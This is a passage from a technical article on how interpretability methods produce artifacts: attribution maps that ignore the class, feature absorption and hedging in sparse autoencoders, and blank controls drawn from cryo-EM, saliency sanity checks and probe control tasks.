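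The proof doesn't carry over directly to trained networks, whose weights are not random, so Nie and colleagues offer a looser argument for them. Trained filters in the first layer respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges drop out and the map comes to resemble an outline drawing. Nie and colleagues also compared two neurons in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, a widely used image classifier. They found that the weights leading into the two neurons had very similar distributions, and inferred that the map would be nearly the same whichever neuron or class it started from. This inference is rather weak, because two neurons can have the same distribution of weights even if their large weights are on different inputs.

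Their experiments are more convincing. In one, they altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby (a tall fur hat). The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided map hardly changed. Tests that randomize a trained network's weights give similar results.

Researchers disagree about whether the guided maps help explain a network's decisions. Nie and colleagues concluded that the maps are in principle unrelated to those decisions. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, proved that a wider family of rules recovers the input, under the weaker assumption that the random weights favour no direction. But they read the maps as the part of the input that the network uses to decide. Their theorem can't support that reading by itself, because it is about a random network with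 one hidden layer, which has not learned to decide anything, so they rely on experiments such as feeding the maps back into trained networks. In a trained network the filters do determine which patches survive, so a guided map is some evidence about what the early layers respond to, but it is poor evidence about why the network classified an image as "dog" and not "cat".

### Rules that lose the later layers

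Several other attribution methods pass the class score backward through the network one layer at a time. Under the z⁺-rule, each neuron divides its share of the score, called its relevance, among the neurons below it in proportion to their positive contributions, ignoring negative ones. Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation and one common version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) all use this rule. Each backward step multiplies the relevances by a matrix with no negative entries, so the whole backward pass is a product of such matrices.

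Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved that a long product of this kind converges to a matrix of rank one, which means that it has the form C = cγᵀ for two fixed vectors c and γ. For any vector v arriving from the later layers,

Cv = (γ·v)c

so the result is always the same pattern c multiplied by a number. Programs rescale attribution maps before displaying them, which removes most of what that number could have told the viewer.

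In an example small enough to check by hand, every layer has two neurons and the matrix with rows (0.7, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6). The map for "cat" starts with all its relevance on the first neuron, and the map for "dog" starts with all its relevance on the second.

| Layers passed | "cat" | "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
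| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

Mixing with positive amounts can only bring the two vectors closer together. Subtraction could push them apart again, but the z⁺-rule never subtracts.

The theorem applies to an infinite sequence of matrices that converges to a limit in which no column is all zeros and no two columns are at right angles. A real network has finitely many layers, so the product of its matrices only approaches rank one. According to Sixt and colleagues, fully connected layers meet the conditions. Convolutional layers with filters one pixel wide meet them only within each location, so the later layers can still change how bright each region of the map is. Wider filters overlap and spread the convergence across the image, though more slowly.

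Sixt and colleagues then measured this convergence in real networks. They placed two random relevance vectors at the final layer, propagated both down to the input, and compared their directions. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, another image classifier, nearly all the altered rules brought the two vectors to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 (1 means the same direction). For one photograph, the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable. The proof covers only the z⁺-rule, so the evidence for PatternAttribution, and for versions of LRP that keep some negative relevance, comes mainly from measurements like these. Guided backpropagation also loses information from the later layers, but its extra ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear, so it needs the separate explanation that Nie and colleagues gave.

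Methods that use the true gradient avoid this convergence, including SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which average the gradient over many inputs. LRP-z, a version of LRP, also avoids it, because in networks built from ReLUs, linear layers and max-pooling it equals the gradient multiplied by the input. Methods that only alter the input and measure the output, such as covering part of an image, have no backward pass that could converge. DeepLIFT was the only altered rule in the study that did not converge, and it lets positive and negative relevance mix. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, DeepLIFT converged as the theory predicted, which is good evidence that they had found the cause.

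A method without this problem can still have others that follow from its equations. Suppose a score rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. At x = 3 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map assigns nothing to x even though x produced the entire score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) catalogues this and similar failures, and traces many of them to choices that papers do not state.

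Users may have missed the convergence because most pictures in the standard image collections show a single kind of object. A map that ignores the class will still highlight the right animal if the picture contains only one. Sixt and colleagues also note that people can easily blame the network for a strange map, since nobody knows what the correct map would look like.

### Absorption

Each of the two terms in an SAE's loss produces its own artifacts. The best studied is feature absorption, which *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) identified and named. It arises when one concept implies another, as a word being "short" implies that it starts with S.

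Let a and b be perpendicular unit vectors, where a is the direction for "starts with S" and b is the direction for "short". The activations are then a for most words starting with S and a + b for "short", but never b alone. Two dictionaries can reconstruct all of these activations exactly.

| Input | Latents used by {a, b} | Cost | Latents used by {a, (a + b)/√2} | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | first at 1 | 1 | first at 1 | 1 |
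| a + b | both at 1 | 2 | second at √2 | 1.41 |

The loss includes the sum of the activations multiplied by λ. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so the second has a lower loss because its activations have a smaller average sum. If a occurs alone in 20% of inputs and with b in 5%, that average falls from 0.30 to 0.27. Under the second dictionary, the latent that looks like "starts with S" is active on "sample" and "stone" but not on "short". A researcher who trusted its label would conclude that the network had not represented the first letter of "short".

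Training can also reach this solution by small steps. Chanin and colleagues consider an encoder that reads the general concept with a − δb and a decoder that writes the special case as b + δa, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (complete absorption). Reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and the sparsity penalty on "short" is 2 − δ, so every increase in δ lowers the loss. In their version, the second decoder vector grows longer as δ rises, which lets the penalty fall to 1 at δ = 1. If all decoder vectors must have length one, as in the table, the penalty is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which also falls as δ rises.

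An SAE that caps the number of active latents has no such penalty, but absorption still helps it. Merging the two concepts frees a place under the cap, which the SAE can use to reduce error elsewhere. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in simulation. They also trained an SAE on a simulated dataset of four concepts, and it recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one concept implied another, those two showed absorption and the other two did not. If the general concept varied in strength, its latent sometimes activated weakly instead of staying at zero.

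Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, derives a threshold for a merger in the other direction, where specific concepts such as apple, banana and pear collapse into a shared direction for fruit. Suppose each active latent costs λ, k of the specific concepts are active together, and leaving out what is distinctive about each adds α² to the error. Separate latents cost kλ, and a single shared latent costs λ + kα², so the shared latent is cheaper when λ is above

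λ_c = α²k/(k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active concepts and about 0.31 for five. It is infinite for one, so SAE training does not favor this kind of merging when a specific concept occurs without its siblings.

### Hedging and shrinkage

Making the dictionary smaller might seem to prevent absorption, since an SAE with no spare latents can't give "short" one of its own. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that this causes a different artifact. Keep the same data, with a alone in 20% of inputs and a + b in 5%, but allow only one latent, whose single direction d serves as both encoder and decoder. If d = a, the latent reconstructs a perfectly and misses b whenever b occurs, for an average squared error of 0.050. Tilting d away from a by an angle θ towards b makes the reconstruction of a slightly worse and that of a + b better. The error is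 lowest when

tan 2θ = 2q/p

where p is the frequency of a alone and q the frequency of a + b. Here θ is about 13 degrees and the error drops to 0.038. The best single latent therefore contains b at about 0.24 times the strength of a. When Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with one latent on concepts with these frequencies, they found a ratio of about a quarter.

No setting of the sparsity penalty prevents the mixing in this case, because b never occurs without a, so mixing in b doesn't make the latent active more often. If b sometimes occurs alone, a strong enough penalty can prevent the mixing. If the two concepts are negatively correlated, the latent includes a negative amount of b, and a stronger penalty doesn't help. Hedging requires only that two concepts be correlated, as nearly every pair of concepts in a language model probably is to some degree.

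The third artifact makes latent activations too low, and resembles compression by the microtome knife. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) calls it shrinkage. The size of the shift depends on a rule that decoder vectors have length one. Without that rule, an SAE could make a decoder vector ten times longer and the activation ten times smaller, which would reduce the penalty to a tenth without changing the reconstruction.

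| Artifact | Part of the design responsible | What happens to a latent | Gets worse with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | Penalty on the size of activations | It reads too low | A heavier penalty |
| Absorption | Penalty or cap on active latents | It misses special cases | A wider dictionary |
| Hedging | Reconstruction error | It mixes in a correlated concept | A narrower dictionary |

### How much of this appears in trained models

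These calculations predict the direction of an error, but not how many latents in a given SAE are affected. That number depends on how the network stores its concepts and how often they occur together, both of which researchers wanted to learn from the SAE. To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues therefore chose a property they could check independently, the first letter of a word. They trained probes to read it from the activations of Gemma-2-2B, then looked for words on which the probe was right but the latents for that letter were all zero.

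In one SAE from layer 3, latent 6510 appears to represent "starts with S". It detects these words fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1). But it is inactive on the word "short", where latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, is active instead. The direction of latent 1085 contains only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as that of latent 6510, but latent 1085 is about five times as active, so it supplies a similar amount. When the researchers set latent 1085 to zero, Gemma became worse at naming the first letter.

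Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that Google DeepMind had released for Gemma and smaller sets they trained on models from the Llama and Qwen families. Wider and sparser SAEs showed more absorption. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) used the same first-letter method on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They measured an absorption rate of 0.49 for a standard recent SAE design with 65,536 latents, of which 40 were active on average.

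A rate near one half is high, but other concepts could have much lower rates than spelling, because the first letter is an unusually broad concept with thousands of special cases, each a common token that may well have its own latent. However, Chanin and colleagues think their measure underestimates the total, since it counts only clear cases, where the letter's latents are completely inactive and a single other latent has taken over. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to another position in the text.

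Hedging is harder to measure because researchers don't know which concepts a dictionary lacks. In the hedging study, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training both it and a copy without the additions. If the old latents had been carrying pieces of the missing concepts, their directions should shift as the new latents took over those pieces. The shift was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but even at 65,536, the widest they tried, it was above the level expected from noise. In another SAE they added a single latent, which came to respond to style sheet links in web pages. The old latent that lost the most to it responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in those links. This agrees well with the derivation, though the measure doesn't show what fraction of a typical latent is contamination.

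The derivation of absorption also assumes that the network stores "starts with S" and "short" as separate directions. If it instead stored a single direction for "short" with the first letter built in, the activations would be the same, a for the other words and a + b for "short". The SAE would then learn the same merged latent, but that latent would accurately describe the network. Researchers therefore can't tell from a merged latent which kind of network they have.

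### Changing the loss

When an artifact follows from a particular term in the loss, researchers can try changing that term, much as a microscopist might adjust the concentration of a fixative. Rajamanoharan and colleagues' gated SAE does this for shrinkage. It uses one calculation to decide which latents are active and another to estimate how strongly they activate, and applies the penalty only to the first. In typical settings this removed the shrinkage, and gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents for similar reconstruction quality.

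Matryoshka SAEs are meant to prevent absorption. They contain a small dictionary inside a larger one, often with several sizes in between, and each must reconstruct the input using only its own latents. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the latent for "starts with S". If that latent is active on "short", the small dictionary misses b and has a squared error of 1. If it stays at zero, the small dictionary misses both a and b, and the error is 2. With a light sparsity penalty, absorption therefore no longer lowers the total loss.

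Bussmann and colleagues found that the Matryoshka design reduced the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05 and needed one latent per first letter on average, compared with three for the standard design. But it explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. They conclude that problems like absorption are "artifacts of myopic training objectives" and not fundamental limits of SAEs.

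The hedging calculation suggests less reason for optimism, because the inner dictionaries are narrow and narrow dictionaries hedge. The one-latent dictionary in the example will still tilt its direction towards b. Chanin and colleagues found this in simulation. They also found that hedging adds some of b to the encoder while absorption subtracts it, and that the two nearly cancel when the inner dictionary's loss is given a quarter of its usual weight. On Gemma-2-2B, a milder reduction improved several benchmark scores over both the ordinary and the Matryoshka designs, but no single weight can balance the two artifacts for every concept. *Tree SAE* (2026) builds pairs of general and specific latents directly into the dictionary.

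Removing a known artifact does not guarantee that the remaining latents are right. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training does not make an SAE find the same features in every run. When Korznikov and colleagues planted known features in artificial data, a Matryoshka SAE missed most of them, even though the features occurred independently and training therefore did not favor absorption or hedging.

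## Blank controls for attribution maps and probes

Researchers can detect an artifact, even if they don't know how it arises, by running the whole procedure on a blank, meaning material that lacks the structure they are looking for. If the structure appears in the blank too, finding it in the real specimen is no evidence that the specimen contains it. Electron microscopists learned the value of blanks partly from a demonstration that produced a portrait of Albert Einstein from random noise.

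### Einstein from noise

Cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) avoids most of the preparation that created the mesosome. The microscopist freezes a thin film of protein solution so fast that no ice crystals form, then images the molecules without fixative or stain. The electron dose has to be low to avoid damaging the protein, so each image contains far more noise than signal. Researchers get a clear picture by averaging thousands of images of identical molecules. The molecules lie at different positions and angles, so a program first shifts and rotates each image until it best matches a reference picture, called the template.

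This alignment can create a false structure. Even in an image of pure noise, some alignment will match the template best by chance, and the program picks that one. Averaging many such images cancels most of the noise but keeps their slight resemblance to the template. *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM*, an interview with the microscopist Helen Saibil, reprints a 2009 demonstration by Shatsky and colleagues in which 1,000 images of white noise, aligned to a photograph of Einstein, average to his face.

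The size of the effect is easy to work out in an idealized case. Let the template have 1,000 pixels and length one, and let every pixel of every noise image be an independent draw with mean zero and standard deviation one. The score of an alignment is the dot product of the image and the template, which is then also a draw with standard deviation one. The best of 1,000 independent draws is about 3.2 on average. Each aligned image therefore contains about 3.2 units of the template, along with noise in the other 999 directions whose total length is about 32. Averaging M images keeps the 3.2 and shrinks the rest to √(1000/M), so the correlation with the template is about

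r = 3.2 / √(3.2² + 1000/M)

| Noise images averaged | Correlation with the template |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.995 |

More data usually protects researchers from flukes, but here it makes the false image sharper.

The example assumes that the 1,000 alignments are independent, which isn't true of a real photograph, since moving it by one pixel hardly changes it. *Einstein from Noise* (Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory, 2024) analyzes what happens without that assumption. It splits the image into waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests lie). As the number of noise images, M, grows, the phases of the average converge to those of the template, with a mean squared error that falls as 1/M. Edges and outlines depend mainly on the phases, so the average becomes a recognizable likeness, though not an exact copy,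 because the magnitudes need not match.

If the image is also very large and no single wave dominates it, the magnitudes do match, apart from a common factor of σ√(2 log d), where d is the number of pixels and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For 1,000 pixels the formula gives 3.7, while the factor in the example is 3.2, because the formula is exact only in the limit of infinitely many pixels. The proofs cover shifts that wrap around at the edge of the image. Real cryo-EM also requires estimating three-dimensional rotations. Balanov and colleagues expect a similar bias there but have not proved it.

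A template can bias the result even before alignment. The program first has to find the molecules in large, noisy micrographs, often by keeping patches that correlate with a template. Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory (2025), in *Structure from Noise*, ran such a program on 1,000 simulated micrographs of pure noise and collected 200,000 patches. They then had RELION, a standard cryo-EM program, sort and average the patches without a reference. The averages closely resembled the template used to pick the patches. A researcher who checked only the sorting and averaging would have found nothing wrong, because RELION never received the template.

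### The HIV envelope trimer

In 2013 this problem became part of a public dispute. Mao and colleagues published *Molecular Architecture of the Uncleaved HIV-1 Envelope Glycoprotein Trimer*, which mapped the protein spike that HIV uses to attach to human cells, at a reported resolution of about 6 ångströms (0.6 nanometres). Several microscopists replied in the same journal that the images might be mostly or entirely noise. Richard Henderson's reply, *Avoiding the Pitfalls of Single Particle Cryo-Electron Microscopy*, had "Einstein from noise" in its subtitle. Mao and colleagues defended their structure.

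Three later papers, published that October, arrived at similar maps with three helices where Mao and colleagues had a cavity. *HIV Structural Studies Undermine Prior Work*, Grant's news report in *The Scientist*, says that some scientists called for a retraction. The disagreement alone could not show that the images were noise, because the groups' ways of engineering the protein might also explain it, as *Physics Today*'s *Structure of important HIV protein disputed* (2013) noted.

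After the images became public, *Validation of 3D EM Reconstructions* (Heymann, 2015) compared them with a blank, an equal number of pure-noise images. None of the 124,478 images in the dataset had a recognizable structure, and Heymann couldn't tell whether the protein should look light or dark, so he tried both. He aligned each set to the published map and compared the resolutions they appeared to reach. The results were nearly the same at every set size above about a hundred images, and the noise was as consistent with the 6-ångström claim as the data were.

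Heymann then repeated the alignment using only detail coarser than 20 ångströms. Any real detail in the images finer than that should have appeared in the average without help from the template, but the resolution stopped at 18 ångströms.

He had also run the comparison with noise on two uncontroversial datasets, a large blood protein from the keyhole limpet and a virus that infects ocean bacteria. In both, the real images gave much better reconstructions than noise did. Without these cases, the HIV result could have meant that the test was too weak to detect good data. The result means that the HIV images were no evidence for the published map, though it doesn't prove the map wrong, because a template might be correct for other reasons.

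### Safeguards in cryo-EM

Microscopists usually estimate resolution by splitting the images into halves, building a map from each, and measuring how well the maps agree at each level of detail. This measure is the Fourier shell correlation, or FSC, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for none. It fails if both halves share a template. In the idealized example, two separate sets of 500 noise images aligned to the same template have averages that correlate with each other at

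3.2² / (3.2² + 2) = 0.84

even though they have no image in common. If researchers instead align each set to its own unrelated template, the correlation is close to zero. They therefore have to keep the halves apart from the beginning, and refine each against its own reference. Chen, McMullan and colleagues (2013), in *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution*, wrote that specialists had known this for at least twelve years without widely adopting it. One reason they gave was that overfitted results look better and impress colleagues and funders.

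Chen and colleagues proposed a test that works with any procedure. The researcher makes a second copy of the dataset and replaces all detail finer than some chosen resolution with noise of the same strength, which is as simple as randomizing the phases. Both copies then go through exactly the same processing. Beyond the chosen resolution the second copy has no signal, so any agreement between its two half-maps must come from the processing. If FSCₜ is the agreement for the original data and FSCₙ for the altered copy, the agreement due to real structure is

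FSC_true = (FSCₜ − FSCₙ) / (1 − FSCₙ)

With values of 0.5 and 0.2, for instance, the formula gives 0.375. For images of the enzyme beta-galactosidase, a procedure with a shared reference gave an apparent resolution of 6.3 ångströms, or 7.0 after correction with the formula. A procedure with independent halves showed no overfitting.

This blank is deliberately partial. It keeps the coarse structure, so it can measure how much fine detail the processing adds but can't show whether the coarse structure came from the starting template. *Baited reconstruction with 2D template matching for high-resolution structure determination* describes a way to check for template bias by leaving randomly chosen parts of a known protein out of the template. If the missing parts appear in the average, they must have come from the images.

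### Randomizing a network under an attribution map

Because an attribution map needs an input, researchers can make a blank by removing what the network has learned rather than the input image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed two ways to do this, and these tests became the standard blank controls.

In the first test, the researcher replaces a trained network's weights with random ones and computes the map again. The cascading version randomizes the layers one after another from output to input, recomputing the map after each, until no learned weights remain. Another version randomizes one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in the others. For a linear function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient map is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the map. If a method's maps stay the same after randomization, they can't be showing what the weights have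 learned.

In the second test, the researcher shuffles the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a shoe may be labeled a shirt, and trains the same architecture on the shuffled data. A large enough network can memorize the shuffled labels, even though they are unrelated to what is in the pictures. If a method gives this network the same maps as one trained on the true labels, the maps do not depend on the relation between pictures and labels.

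Plain gradients passed, as did Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heat map from the gradients at a late layer. Guided backpropagation failed, as expected from its derivation. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM heat map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, which can look like a sensible explanation even though it involves no trained network.

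The rules that Sixt and colleagues analysed are especially likely to fail the cascading randomization test, because if a backward rule loses the information from the later layers, randomizing those layers can hardly change the map. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests with eight methods and found that all those that leave the gradients unmodified, among which it counts DeepLIFT, responded to randomization. Sixt and colleagues classed DeepLIFT as an altered rule, but it was the only altered rule that did not converge in their measurements, so the results agree.

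How much a map seems to change when the network is randomized depends on how the researcher compares the two versions. A common measure is rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map by attribution and compares the rankings. One attribution method multiplies the gradient by the input, so in an image of a handwritten digit on a black background, the black pixels, whose value is zero, get zero attribution from any network. Suppose these pixels make up 80% of the image, and the gradients at the remaining pixels are unrelated before and after randomization. If the researcher ignores the signs of the attributions, as people often do when drawing a map, the rank correlation is still about 0.98 because both maps rank the same 80% of pixels at the bottom, and the method would fail the test. If the researcher keeps the signs, and positive and negative values are equally common, the correlation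 is about zero and the method would pass.

### Objections to the randomization tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the outcome also depends on the images. In most photograph collections, the object that determines the label is also the most prominent thing in the picture. A correct map for a trained network will then highlight much the same region as a random network's map that merely follows strong edges, so the similarity is little evidence about the method.

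To separate the two, they made images of two objects, such as a digit and a geometric shape. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, and compared the maps from both with those from a random network. Now the trained networks' maps highlighted the relevant object and differed visibly from the random network's. This was true of both plain gradients and guided backpropagation, so guided backpropagation passed the revised test.

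This result is compatible with the earlier finding that guided maps hardly depend on the class. That finding came from comparing two classes within one network, where both share the same early filters. A network trained to name digits and another trained to name shapes can have different early filters. The original test gave good reason to doubt the method, but the claim that the maps are independent of the model was too strong.

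Binder and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, objected to the cascade itself. Randomizing the top layers leaves the layers below untouched, so channels that were strongly active for the photograph are still strongly active. Suppose one channel has an activation of 10 and another an activation of 1, and the layer above gives each of them a new random weight from the same normal distribution. The probability that the strong channel still contributes more to the output is

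(2/π) arctan(10) ≈ 0.94

A faithful map of the half-randomized network should therefore still highlight much of what it highlighted before. As a result, a method can score poorly in the early stages of the cascade because its maps are faithful.

Their other objection is that noise scores well. A program that ignores the network and fills each map with fresh random numbers gets a perfect score, because its maps from before and after randomization are uncorrelated. Less extreme cases are probably more of a problem in practice, since a method with noisy maps gets some of its apparent sensitivity from the noise. Binder and colleagues concluded that the tests are unsuitable for ranking attribution methods.

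*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström et al., 2024) tried to fix the test with two revised versions. The first averages each map over several slightly altered inputs before comparing, which reduces the effect of noise. The second randomizes the whole network at once and measures whether the map becomes more complex, on the assumption that a trained network should produce a more orderly map than a random one. The second version avoids the problems with similarity measures because it doesn't compare maps. However, its assumption may not hold for every network, and the OSER membranes show that order can come from the preparation.

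Researchers still routinely use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which introduces an image classifier designed to be easier to interpret, applies the cascade to the classifier's own maps. Randomization changed the maps a great deal, and the paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test can't support that claim, because a map of random numbers would also have passed. The result does rule out the original worry that the maps merely trace edges in the photograph. After the objections of 2021 and 2023, a pass can establish little more than this, and a failure is a reason to check the images and the similarity measure before rejecting the method.

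### Control tasks for probes

Probes need a different blank because they are themselves trained. Training a probe on a randomized network can show whether its success depends on what the network learned, but the probe may still score high. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained probes to read grammatical categories from language networks with random, frozen weights. The probes did strikingly well, but this success disappeared when they had less training data. A likely explanation is that the random networks preserved the identity of each word, and the probes learned from their many labelled examples that "table" is usually a noun.

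Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a control that measures this ability directly. They kept the network and replaced the labels. For a probe that reads parts of speech, the control task gives every distinct word one part of speech at random and uses it wherever the word occurs. "Table" might always be an adverb, and "quickly" always a noun. The network can't have learned these categories, but a probe can learn them word by word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

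selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The control works only if each word keeps the same random label throughout. If "table" got a new random label at each occurrence, no probe could predict the labels of unseen sentences, so every probe would look selective.

Suppose two probes both reach 95% on real parts of speech, but on the control task one reaches 60% and the other 90%. Their selectivities are 35 and 5 points. The second probe could have obtained most of its accuracy by memorizing words, so its 95% is much weaker evidence of how the network organizes grammar. It may not have memorized them, though, because a probe that can memorize may still use a simpler pattern when there is one.

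The number of adjustable weights gives a rough idea of which probes can memorize. For a layer with 1,000 activations and 45 possible tags, a linear probe has about 45,000 weights. A multilayer probe that first passes the activations through 1,000 hidden units has just over a million, and can also combine activations in ways that a linear probe can't. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were about as accurate as multilayer probes and more selective. For a more complex task, finding which words in a sentence depend on each other, multilayer probes were more accurate. Restricting the multilayer probes made them more selective with little loss of accuracy, but dropout, the most popular restriction, often did not help.

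*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a puzzling control result. Its probe is a trained prompt that leads a language model to name the part of speech itself. The probe reached 74.48% on the control task, only about 20 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the network can still contribute when the labels are random. The control labels depend only on which word is present, and a language model's activations carry that information in a convenient form. If the probe were learning the control task without help from the network, it should learn it equally well from any network's activations.

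The control therefore has to target the particular shortcut that a researcher suspects, and word identity is only one possibility. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) illustrates another, which is position in the reasoning. The study took hidden states (activations) from different steps of a language model's written reasoning, copied them into the model, and trained probes to predict which of them would recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning recovered it more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting how far along a state was, without finding anything that distinguished a useful state from its neighbours.

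The researchers made two controls for position. In one, they gave all states from the same position a single random label, which a probe could predict only by recognizing the position. In the other, they shuffled the true labels among the states at each position, which preserved the advantage of early positions but removed any connection between the labels and individual states. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for those trained on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for those trained on Qwen 2.5 7B. Position can't explain this difference, but some other property that varies among states at the same position could.

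### The information-theoretic reply

Selectivity favours simple probes. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that this is a mistake if the aim is to find out how much a network's activations reveal about a property. They measured this as the mutual information between the property T and the activations R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before the activations are known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. No one can compute H(T | R) exactly, but the average loss of any probe on new data is at least as large. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information the activations contain about the property. If H(T) is 3 bits and a linear probe has a loss of 0.6 bits, the activations contain at least 2.4 bits about the property. If a multilayer probe reduces the loss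 to 0.4 bits, they contain at least 2.6. Rejecting the multilayer probe for being too powerful would therefore make the estimate worse.

The argument has an awkward consequence for probing in general. A network computes its activations from the sentence S, and computation can't add information about the property that the sentence lacked, so

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

The two sides are equal if different sentences always produce different activations, because one could then, in principle, recover the sentence from the activations. Networks with random weights usually meet this condition too. By this measure, a trained network's activations contain no more information about parts of speech than an untrained network's, or than the text itself.

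Pimentel and colleagues accepted this consequence and proposed comparing the activations with a simpler baseline, such as a vector for each word that stays the same in every context. The activations carried modestly more information about parts of speech than that baseline did. Researchers can use this comparison to measure what context adds, and a control task to measure how much a probe could have learned on its own.

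Most people who train probes, however, want to know whether the network has encoded a property in a form that its later layers can easily use. Limiting the probe makes sense for that purpose, because the next layer is limited too. The next layer can use a property that a linear probe can read in a single step, but it may be unable to use one that takes a million weights to extract. Pimentel and colleagues are right about total information, but there seems to be little reason to study a network's activations to learn the total when the input sentence already contains it. Selectivity measures accessibility imperfectly, but it is still more useful than total information for most claims about networks.

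By late 2026, control tasks were textbook material. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, presents selectivity as the baseline for a probe's accuracy and takes high selectivity to mean that the activations genuinely encode the property. A safer conclusion is that the probe did not get its accuracy from the one shortcut the control task allowed.

### The dead salmon and the choice of comparison

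*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies one statistical argument to these cases. Its title refers to a 2009 brain scan in which Craig Bennett and colleagues showed a dead salmon photographs of people and asked it to judge what emotion they were feeling. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks, and the usual analysis tests each block separately for a response. If there are 8,000 blocks and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, about eight will seem to respond by chance. The standard correction makes the threshold for each block stricter as the number of blocks rises.

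Probing can go wrong in the same way. Training a probe at each of 26 layers and ten prompt positions gives 260 results. If there is nothing to find, about 13 of them will still look significant at the usual 5% threshold. The same correction would address these false positives.

But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is mostly about results that no correction of this sort would remove. Attribution maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and these results are not due to chance. The paper proposes treating an explanation as an estimate, like a slope that a statistician fits to data. Researchers should then report how uncertain the estimate is and test it against a specific alternative account of what the network computes, which for many claims should be something other than chance.

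A simple version of such a test uses randomized networks. The researcher applies the method to the trained network and gets a score t, then applies it to K randomized copies and counts how many score at least as high. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies scoring at least t) / (1 + K)

Suppose a probe reads some property from a trained network with 85% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. With a few thousand test examples, the difference is far too large to be explained by lucky guessing. Suppose the researcher then trains the same kind of probe on 99 randomized copies of the network, and five of them reach 85% or more. The p-value is (5 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.06, so an accuracy 35 points above guessing is not unusual for a network that has learned nothing. The result still shows that the property can be read from the activations, but it is now much weaker evidence that training put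 it there.

A p-value can be small even when training makes little difference. If all 99 copies had scored between 83% and 84%, the trained network would have beaten every one of them and p would be 0.01, but training would account for only one or two percentage points of the 85%. Researchers therefore need to report the size of the difference along with the p-value, much as Chen and colleagues estimated how much of the agreement between two maps was real.

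*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also raises a problem that blank controls can't detect. Sometimes several explanations fit all the evidence equally well, which statisticians call a lack of identifiability. Suppose two activations, h₁ and h₂, are equal on every input in a dataset, and a property depends on their common value. A probe that reads only h₁, one that reads only h₂ and one that averages them will make identical predictions. All three may beat every randomized network by a wide margin, and a researcher who happened to train the first would report that the network stores the property in h₁. More inputs of the same kind would not expose the mistake. The researcher would have to know to look for inputs on which h₁ and h₂ differ, because the three probes could give different predictions only on those.

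## Blank controls for sparse autoencoders

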